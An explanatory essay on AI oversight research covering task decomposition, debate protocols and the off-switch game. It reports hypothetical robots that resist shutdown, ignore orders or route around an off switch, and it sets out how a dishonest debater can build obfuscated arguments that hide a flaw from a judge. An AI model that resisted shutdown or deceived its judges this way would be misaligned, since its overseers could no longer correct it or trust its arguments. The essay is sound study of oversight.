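In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that nobody should have needed these experiments. He called his post an uncharitable rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder. His main evidence was that companies have strong reasons to divide up thinking well, yet do it badly. He didn't blame selfishness, since he thought most bureaucrats were decent people trying to help. He thought the scarce things were coordination and good interfaces between different people's work.

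Wentworth gave the example of a lawyer and a business owner writing a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for, and the lawyer knows the law. He expected a business owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the pair. People have faced this problem for centuries and have had strong incentives to solve it. He granted that production lines and competitive markets divide up work successfully. But iterated amplification has to split nearly everything it meets, including the sub-problems, and he thought one sub-problem that people can't split could ruin the result.

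An engineer who agreed with him described teams of ten people who designed complex devices by constantly explaining things to one another. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm, and only someone who understood both would see that. The engineer thought the project would collapse if the ten were replaced with 100 people who each spent a tenth of the time.

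Wentworth also gave a concrete example of a risk Christiano had acknowledged, that some ideas might spread through the team because they are good at spreading. Deep in a large tree, somebody might ignore the assigned question and send up a message that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, even honest workers would each pass it on, whether or not it is true.

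Wentworth cited the relay experiment as confirmation, and said that its players had utterly failed to divide up the problems. A participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn. He thought this basically matched the published write-up, but Goldhaber and Evans reported a more mixed result. For example, on a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on one another's work and got the right answer.

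### Does a tree of copies behave like an office?

Several people replied that an office is a poor model for a tree of AI copies. Wei Dai pointed out that economists attribute most organisational inefficiency to participants having different interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have to work out who knows what and whose contribution helped. He had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who seemed to want the same thing. Dai accepted that this takes a lot of work, but argued that a tree with practically unlimited free labour could do a lot of it. Dai was also sceptical of the scheme, and objected mainly to Wentworth's confidence.

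Rohin Shah argued that developers who reuse one model for every worker only have to teach it to cooperate well once, whereas an office has to train each employee. Wentworth agreed but said that if the scheme depends on elaborate protocols, researchers should be testing them on people now. Shah also noted that the imitated team roughly doubles each round, so after 100 rounds it would have about 2¹⁰⁰ members and might have strategies no human office could use. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that one could defend any failing idea by saying it might behave differently at enormous scale. Shah conceded that size is a reason for optimism only if adding workers already helps at smaller scales.

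Shah had also predicted the relay result before anyone played. For one hard problem, he expected relay to take more than 50 times as long as working alone. On an easier problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes and solve it alone. He still thought amplification might work. Because both sides expected the result, it is weak evidence for either. According to Shah, Ought tended to choose hard tasks on which success would support a case for safety, rather than tasks on which failure would show that factored cognition doesn't work.

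Wentworth's examples give good reason to expect that most attempts to divide up hard thinking will go badly, but they don't show that the approach fails in principle. To show that, he would need to identify a necessary sub-problem that no tree of workers can split, however large the tree and however practised its workers.

### A million steps without an error

Language models made much larger experiments possible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier tests, leading models asked for the whole solution at once usually failed beyond five or six disks.

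Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Each call received the current position, the previous move and a general strategy, and returned one move and the new position. The researchers discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes. The system completed all the moves without a mistake.

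Voting works here because even a small lead makes an error very unlikely. Suppose a call is right with probability *p* and there is only one possible wrong answer. The right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ), and the chance of completing *s* steps without an error is that number to the power *s*. If each call is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a million-step run without voting has practically no chance of success. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to about 36 per cent, and a lead of four raises it to about 99 per cent. The calculation assumes errors are independent and *p* is above one half.

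The researchers supplied the decomposition in advance. Every prompt contained a rule for choosing the move: if the last move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can think of one. They also report that models asked to solve the puzzle without being given a strategy most often suggest this one, but the puzzle is famous and its solutions are known.

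This result counts against one argument that dividing up work fails in principle, which is that small errors must pile up until any very long chain of narrow workers breaks down. It doesn't bear on Yudkowsky's example of inventing Hessian-free optimization, where the workers would have to find the plan. It also doesn't test his claim that such a team must be either weak or impossible for its members to understand, because people had written the plan and knew what the whole system was doing.

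### When the pieces are too small

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a task on which the same approach fails. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of *n* coloured pieces swap places on a one-dimensional board, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves, or only 195 with 13 pieces a side. They gave the models the solution strategy, but o4-mini, making one move per call with voting, solved the 13-piece version in none of 50 runs.

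The model made most of its mistakes on a few hard steps, where it was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on such steps more likely. If each call picks the correct move 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct move to about 23 per cent. A worker who sees only the current position also can't notice that an earlier move was a mistake.

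To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé gave the workers more context. When several one-move answers disagreed, they asked the model to plan eight moves ahead, from both the current position and the one before it, and counted what each plan implied for the disputed move. Looking ahead sometimes exposes a bad move by showing that it leads to a contradiction later. With this change, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76 per cent of runs. The failure is therefore evidence against making every piece as small as possible, not against dividing up the task. It fits the engineer's complaint that people need to understand more than their own part, although here a few extra moves of context were often enough.

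### Who finds the split?

Meyerson and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment in which the system found the decomposition itself. Some model calls proposed ways to split a task into two simpler ones and combine the answers, others voted on the proposals, and the process repeated to a fixed depth. With enough voting, the system solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers, and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers. This is closer to what Christiano's proposal needs, and it shows that models can choose their own splits in at least one case. But long multiplication already has a standard method for splitting it up, which is taught in schools, and nobody has a comparable method for inventing a new way to train neural networks.

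A fair test of the 2018 disagreement would need a problem with no known procedure for solving it, workers who see only their own pieces, and a system that chooses the pieces. One clear success would refute the claim that such thinking can't be divided, at least for that kind of problem. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a better decomposition might exist. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems have no workable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

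## Has the obfuscated-arguments objection to debate been answered?

Debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Like iterated amplification, it depends on splitting hard questions into easier ones, but the debaters follow only one branch of the argument, and the judge looks only at the end of it. In 2020 two researchers reported that a dishonest debater can exploit this by building an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Theorists have since published three replies. The second contained a mathematical error, and the third comes with a proof that, on certain assumptions, part of the objection cannot be answered.

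### Following one branch

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI that writes a large change to a program. A second AI reviews the code and claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step, which calls a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A human can check this last claim quickly, without understanding the rest of the code.

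In a recursive debate, the debaters keep splitting the disputed claim until what remains is simple enough to judge. If an argument has 1,048,576 steps and each round halves the part in dispute, one step is left after 20 rounds. If the argument is wrong, and the honest debater always picks a half that contains an error, the judge will find an error in that last step.

The 2018 paper turned this idea into a theorem. Under the theorem, a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE by watching a debate, provided both debaters have unlimited computing power. A polynomial-time judge is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual rough standard for what a computer can feasibly do. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with similarly limited memory, however long it takes.

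Unlimited computing power matters because the honest debater has to know, in every round, which half contains the error. An unlimited debater can find out by checking everything. Nobody expected real AI systems to do that, but the researchers hoped these systems would have learned concepts good enough to spot the faulty half anyway.

### Debates about icebergs

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters. The questions were physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The judges knew less physics than the debaters. To qualify, a judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

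The tests exposed several weaknesses that the team thought it could fix. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the team made both sides state explicit claims. Dishonest debaters also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. In debates between people, a teammate who has seen only the debate up to that point can answer instead.

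The team had no fix for what it called obfuscated arguments. In these, the dishonest debater makes a long argument with a few false steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

An honest debater can say that a long dishonest argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other says contains a mistake, without locating one. Checking a few steps rarely helps, because almost every step of the dishonest argument is correct, as is every step of the honest one.

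As far as Barnes and her colleagues could tell, they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. For comparison, they also wrote out parts of two honest arguments. Each had around 30 claims when less than half of it was written, and an error in any one of many claims could undermine the conclusion. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

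Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when good play takes too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often create this situation in ordinary language, on ordinary questions. Their evidence is informal. They give example arguments but no success rates, and when a commenter asked whether they had checked if other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, the answer was "not systematically". They were also less sure that the tactic helps in free-form debates, where a dishonest debater has many easier tricks.

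### A recipe for arguments nobody can fault

To build an obfuscated argument, the debater starts with an answer to defend, true or false. The debater then picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the procedure. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated so many false assumptions that the original answer is easy to defend.

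In formal logic the recipe works exactly. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is false, only the first assertion is false, because logicians count "A implies F" as true whenever A is false. If A is true, only the second is false. Anyone who can't tell whether A is true therefore can't tell which assertion is false. Splitting both assertions in the same way gives four, of which one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, one of them false, and a judge who checks one at random has a less than 0.1 per cent chance of finding it.

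Barnes and Christiano also use RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, to illustrate the problem. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a primality test, which can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false. But an honest debater who could always tell which one is false could find the factors by repeating the question for other values of X, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can insist that the proof contains a mistake somewhere.

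They did not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might persuade the judge that mistakes in a proof about primality tests are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. Failing to find a mistake would then be good evidence for the proof but poor evidence for the claims about factors. A commenter also asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later used a version of the example to explain the problem, but the objection depends on the physics arguments, where honest and dishonest reasoning look much more alike.

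Other commenters suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious type. But an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend to a layperson. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean, without having an argument that a judge could check.

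Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. The argument could be small enough to search thoroughly, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments, and they thought iterated amplification had the same problem.

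### Writing out the whole argument

One way to avoid the problem is to give up recursion. In 2020, a commenter suggested that both debaters write out a complete argument in language the judge understands, then quote the passages they dispute. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras turned a similar idea into a theorem in 2024, under the name doubly-efficient debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post about that work, gives the example of an AI that reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn. A researcher writes plain-language instructions, such as "leave out studies with clear methodological flaws". The first AI follows them and records every step, including its prediction of what a human expert would say wherever the instructions call for judgement.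 The second AI points to one step it says is wrong, and a human checks that step.

In the basic version, the human answers at most one question, however long the review is. The honest AI needs little more computing power than the task requires, even if its opponent has far more. A dishonest AI has to write down every step, so it can't hide a flaw in an unwritten one.

The drawback is the length of the transcript. An AI may have learned shortcuts that people can't follow, so a version that people can judge may be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. If the AI takes 1,000 steps and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain, the full transcript has a million steps. If the AI instead wrote down only its own 1,000 steps, let the opponent pick one, and explained that one, it would need 2,000 steps in all.

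But this is recursive debate again, so it has the same problem. The first AI can list 1,000 steps of which exactly one is wrong, without either side knowing which. The opponent can find the error only by having every step explained. The 2024 post proposes testing whether the first AI can really solve problems of that kind by letting the opponent set related problems in which it has secretly planted a solution. This works in some examples and fails in others. So doubly-efficient debate prevents obfuscation, but only for tasks whose whole justification can be written out in full, and debate had been attractive because it was supposed to go beyond those tasks.

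### Alice must say where Bob is wrong

In June 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, which keeps recursion but gives the two debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.

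The scoring compares Bob's probabilities from one round to the next. Suppose he gave a claim a 70 per cent chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into subclaims, and his probabilities for those imply that the original claim is 90 per cent likely. On average, Alice earns 0.2 times the stake for that round, and Bob loses the same amount. If she had said his number was too high, she would have lost that amount instead. In the last round, the scoring compares Bob's probability with the human's judgement.

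This removes most of the benefit of obfuscation. Suppose Alice makes 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that each is 99 per cent likely to be true. If Alice picks one at random and says his estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. She now has to find a mistake in Bob's estimates to gain an advantage, whereas the older protocol required Bob to find the flaw himself, so he lost when neither side could.

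Brown-Cohen and colleagues state two guarantees. Soundness means that if Alice gives wrong answers, Bob can keep her average reward low with computing power comparable to hers. Completeness means that if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim, and has an argument that meets a condition called stability, she can secure a minimum reward whatever Bob does. The stakes rise each round, so even if Bob lies for a long time, Alice gains more when he is caught than she lost before.

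An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims cannot change the probability of the main claim by much. An honest Alice needs this because Bob can otherwise spread a large error across many subclaims. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims, all true and all necessary, and Bob dishonestly says the main claim is about 5 per cent likely. When Alice splits it, he gives each subclaim a probability of 97 per cent. If he treats them as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so his estimates are consistent. He was 95 points off on the main claim but is only three points off on each subclaim. Alice can see that he is lying but can point only to a tiny error. In a stable argument, errors of three points would not add up to a large one.

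Soundness concerns the case in which Alice is wrong, so it doesn't require stability. In that case, an unstable argument makes it easier for Bob to cast doubt on her, which is the right result. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, however, the protocol rejects them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

They point out an exception themselves, in which safety does depend on an assumption about the argument. They show that a stable argument exists if there are enough independent pieces of evidence for every question the judge would have to answer. The stable argument takes a majority vote over the evidence, a method that John von Neumann devised for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. But developers who rely on converting an argument this way need to know that the evidence is independent, or the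 new argument may not settle the original question. They can't learn this just by asking the judge about each piece.

The soundness guarantee also has limits. It holds on average over many questions, so Bob may fail on a particular one. The proof builds Bob's strategy by gradually correcting his estimates until Alice can't tell them from the truth, but each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy of moderate size exists, but training would have to find it. The strategy's size also grows roughly as 4 to the power of the number of subclaims, a factor of about a million for ten.

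A co-author explained in an online discussion that Bob also has to know what Alice knows, as he would if both were copies of the same model. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to exploit weaknesses in her argument that Bob can't see.

### Barnes's response

Barnes was impressed by the technical work and called the formalization a big accomplishment. But she didn't think people should change their minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions recursively. She found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the title a bit misleading and said the protocol did not solve the examples in her original post.

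She had always considered this a problem of completeness. The question in the 2020 post was how a judge could tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. She had never denied that a judge can stay safe from the dishonest ones by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but such a judge also rejects the honest ones. Prover-estimator debate does much the same with delicate arguments, though it has a precise rule for which ones to reject and a proof that rejecting those is enough.

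The protocol's announcement had already conceded much of this. It acknowledged that Barnes's original post had discussed the need for stability, and that whether most questions have stable arguments in practice was still unresolved. Replying to Barnes, a co-author agreed that experiments were the next step and said that studies since the original debate paper had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges who engage deeply with the material, and a test of whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

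Barnes's criticism seems right about what the protocol achieves. The paper answers the claim that a dishonest debater can always win by obfuscating, but it does not show how an honest debater could win with a long argument in which every step matters, which is what her examples were about. She expected the title to change. The July 2026 version still has it, although the abstract claims only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

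### The error in the definition of stability

In a footnote to the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error caused by its definition of stability. That definition limited changes in the subclaims' conditional probabilities, while the corrected one limits changes in their marginal probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the last three authors on the new version, found and fixed the error.

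A subclaim's marginal probability is the chance that it is true, taken on its own. Its conditional probability is the chance that it is true given the answers to earlier subclaims. The difference matters when errors can occur together.

Suppose a main claim holds if at least two of three subclaims hold, and all three are true. Bob's estimates may be wrong by up to ten percentage points. If this limit applies to conditional probabilities, he has to give each subclaim at least a 90 per cent chance, whatever the answers to the other two. The main claim looks least likely if he gives each subclaim exactly 90 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that two or more are false is then 2.8 per cent, so the main claim still looks 97.2 per cent likely.

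If the limit applies only to marginal probabilities, Bob can make his errors coincide. He can assign a 5 per cent chance to only the first and second subclaims being false, and the same to each of the other two pairs, which leaves an 85 per cent chance that all three are true. Each subclaim still has a 90 per cent chance of being true, but the main claim has only an 85 per cent chance. This lowers the main claim's probability more than five times as much as independent errors of the same size would. The original definition therefore counted some arguments as stable that are much more fragile once errors can be correlated.

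The footnote does not identify which step of the proof failed. The correction is also incomplete in the July 2026 text. The formal definition still limits conditional probabilities, and the main theorem still requires that errors of size ε in the subclaims move the main claim by less than ε/2. With marginal probabilities, no argument whose subclaims matter can meet this requirement, because Bob can always give a probability of nearly ε to a decisive group of subclaims being false together, which moves the main claim by nearly ε. A fully corrected theorem must therefore use a bound other than ε/2.

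This matters less because the three people who found the error and Brown-Cohen have also written up a different protocol for the same class of problems, with a much shorter proof.

### Checking papers at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) drops the probabilities. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses at once if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues from there, until a human judges the final subclaim.

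They give the example of a statistical assumption that people would accept if most of the published papers on it were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that two-thirds of them, or 66, support the assumption. If most of the papers don't, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17. Bob doesn't have to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1/4, of catching a lie.

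Now suppose Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the assumption. A single lie would change the result, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him reject such an argument without checking anything. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable where human judgement is imprecise, because an argument that one misjudged paper can overturn deserves suspicion anyway.

Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, extends this idea to arguments that aren't majority votes. A set of answers is decisive if reversing all of them would reverse the main claim. Bob gives each of Alice's answers a weight of zero or more, choosing the weights with the smallest total for which every decisive set adds up to at least 1. That total is ρ. He then picks one subclaim at random, with each subclaim's probability equal to its answer's weight divided by ρ. If Alice's main claim is false, her lies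 form a decisive set, because correcting them would reverse the claim. Their weights therefore add up to at least 1, so Bob's chance of picking a lie is at least 1/ρ.

With 66 papers claimed, any 17 are decisive, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or slightly less than 4. With 50 claimed, each paper is decisive by itself, so ρ is 50. In the earlier example of a vote among three subclaims, any two are decisive, so each gets a weight of 1/2 and ρ is 1.5. That is why errors of 10 per cent in the subclaims could add up to 15 per cent in the main claim. Li and colleagues describe stability and fractional block sensitivity as equivalent, which is correct under the marginal definition.

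In a debate of d rounds, Bob's chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the debaters have to repeat the debate on the order of ρᵈ times to catch a lie reliably. Checking everything would mean checking qᵈ final claims, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. With 99 subclaims, ρ equal to 4 and three rounds, ρᵈ is 64 and qᵈ is 970,299. Three hundred debates would catch a lie more than 99 per cent of the time.

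The new protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on each individual question instead of on average, and neither Alice nor Bob does better by departing from honest play. Bob's strategy doesn't depend on Alice's, whereas in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy could depend on hers in complicated ways, which probably makes it harder to train. Alice still has to be able to answer every subclaim in her argument. Like the earlier work, the paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show whether AI systems trained this way would learn to play honestly.

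### What the lower bound says about the original objection

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They give the judge an honest Bob who can see the whole argument tree, and let the pair put questions to human judgement one at a time, choosing each in light of earlier answers. If ρ is at least a certain value at every split, the judge needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions to be right at least 95 per cent of the time. The number of questions their own protocol uses is of the same order, apart from a small factor for extra reliability.

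This bound is very high for an argument in which every subclaim has to be true. Each subclaim is decisive by itself, so ρ equals q and ρᵈ equals qᵈ. If such an argument has ten subclaims at each split and six rounds, it ends in a million claims, and the checkers have to ask about at least 900,000 of them, so random checks save at most 10% of the questions. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the questions put to the human to one, but someone still has to write out and search the whole argument.

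The 2020 recipe produces arguments of this kind, since A and "A implies F" must both be true, and long honest proofs are also of this kind. A developer can set the permitted ρ low, which rejects many arguments of both sorts, or raise it, which requires more debates. The bound therefore supports what Barnes and Christiano said in 2020, that a judge can trust only arguments that are small or robust enough for a random search to find a flaw. The new work defines "robust enough" precisely and gives an efficient way to check arguments that qualify.

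So the objection now applies to fewer arguments. It no longer applies to those that can survive a fair number of mistakes, because a dishonest debater can't hide a decisive set of lies in them from a well-chosen random check. It still applies to long arguments in which any mistake is fatal, and it is now stronger for those because it rests on a proof rather than on a failure to think of a solution.

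The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box. Bob and the judge can ask it questions, but they can't use anything about how it works or guess in advance which answers are likely to be wrong. Mathematicians have found much more powerful protocols for ordinary computations by using the individual steps of the calculation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgement, because it would require something like the source code for how people think.

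They are more open to using what Bob knows. He can solve the same problems as Alice, but their protocol doesn't use that ability. Barnes had a similar hope after the 2025 paper. In the RSA-2048 example, the debaters can quickly tell whether a step in the proof about primality tests is correct because they understand the mathematics, but they have no such insight into where the factors lie. A protocol that could distinguish these cases would let a judge trust some long and fragile arguments. Nobody has found such a protocol or measured how many of the arguments behind important decisions are robust enough not to need one.

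## Does uncertainty about human wishes make a robot accept being switched off?

Iterated amplification and debate are meant to improve the supervision an AI receives. Assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), change the AI's goal instead. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share the goal of satisfying the human's preferences, but only the human knows what these are, so the robot has to learn them from her behavior. Supporters hope such a robot will let people switch it off, because it will treat their attempt to do so as evidence that it has misunderstood their preferences.

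A robot with a fixed goal has an incentive to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. If its only goal is to fetch coffee, it has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proved that uncertainty about the goal can remove this incentive. Critics then changed the proof's assumptions and found cases in which the robot resists again.

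### A game with three moves

In the off-switch game, the robot moves first. It can act without asking, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. She knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only probabilities for that value.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting for a human who never makes a mistake is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the robot should wait.

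The theorem generalises this. With a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Waiting beats acting by the average loss that the human prevents, which is 0.4 × 10 = 4 in the example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational agent worse off on average.

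The robot has to treat the human's decision as information about the action's value. If it thought she decided at random, letting it act with probability *q* whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth only 2*q*, which is never more than 2.

The human also has to be competent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. In the numerical example, if the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*. Once *e* exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, the value of acting immediately, so the robot prefers to act.

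The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it overrides anyone who errs more than 5 per cent of the time. In this example, the robot defers only while the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is completely certain defers only to a perfect human. (The paper's proof sketch for this last point assigns its two formulas to the wrong cases, but the result is correct.)

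Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then σ²*s* − |μ|*c*, where *s* is how steeply, on average, the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and *c* is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain, and more reason to ignore the human when her choices barely depend on what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

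Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that learns too little from the evidence does less useful work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

### A plus sign in the wrong place

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens if the programmers make a mistake. In his example, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes what the human wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ, and the robot can learn about it from her orders. But in one case out of ten, the robot's formula contains a sign error, and it calculates the risky option's value as 2 + 52θ.

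A robot with this fault expects the risky option to be worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than the 1 it expects from the safe option, so nothing it learns about θ makes it choose that option. Both are also better than the 0 it expects from shutting down, so it ignores an order to shut down along the way. Its uncertainty about θ doesn't help because every value it considers gives the same wrong answer. In one case out of 20, the formula is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even if she gained the maximum of 2 in every other case, her average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, so she would be better off without the robot.

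Carey then supposed that the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order. The human can now ask for the safe option and shut the robot down if it takes the risky path anyway, which gives her an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works, it takes that route and her average is negative again. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because robots without the fault then shut down too. A shutdown reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch reduces the robot's reward, but not if it increases that reward even slightly, for example by letting the robot reuse the switch's parts.

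These examples don't contradict the theorem because, as Carey explains, it assumes that the robot draws the right conclusions about θ from what it sees, and a robot with the wrong formula doesn't. Earlier work on obedience in robots had proposed a safeguard in which the robot follows orders for a trial period and then acts on its own only if its model predicted those orders well. Carey responded by describing a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial, then performs the bad action forever.

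*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes this as a debate about whether the robot's behaviour is a feature or a bug. If the robot's beliefs are right, it is a feature, because a robot that sometimes disobeys serves the human better than one that always obeys. Carey's robot disobeys for the same reason, but its beliefs are wrong.

### More rounds, and questions that cost something

A 2022 forum post examined three other assumptions: that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that the robot loses nothing by asking her.

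Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two possible actions, one worth −1 and one worth +1. It proposes the bad one and the human tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey. But with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round, and propose the other action in the next. The post's fix is to let the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". A rational human then orders a shutdown only when the robot has nothing better to offer, so the robot has no reason to refuse.

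The other two assumptions are harder to repair together. People are worse at judging long plans than single actions, so the robot has more reason to ignore their judgment as its plans get longer. It could ask about one small action at a time, but a household robot that asks permission to pick up each mug would be useless. If asking is a burden, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. The post concludes that the original result is very sensitive to its assumptions, but suggests that a robot that asks only when it is really unsure might be preferable to one that always asks. This property would be weaker than the theorem's, and it depends on the robot being unsure at the right times.

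### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) dropped this assumption but kept a rational human and a robot with correct beliefs.

In one of their examples, a robot helps a human delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code written for one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has the following values:

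| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average. With version 2.0 she should agree, because it is worth +2. The average payoff over all four cases is 1. The robot does better if it runs the old code at once and waits only when it has the new code. When the robot waits, the human then knows it has the new code, so she refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, and no other strategy does as well.

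If the robot could tell her which code it has, she could choose correctly in all four cases. The average would be 2, and the robot could always wait. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed.

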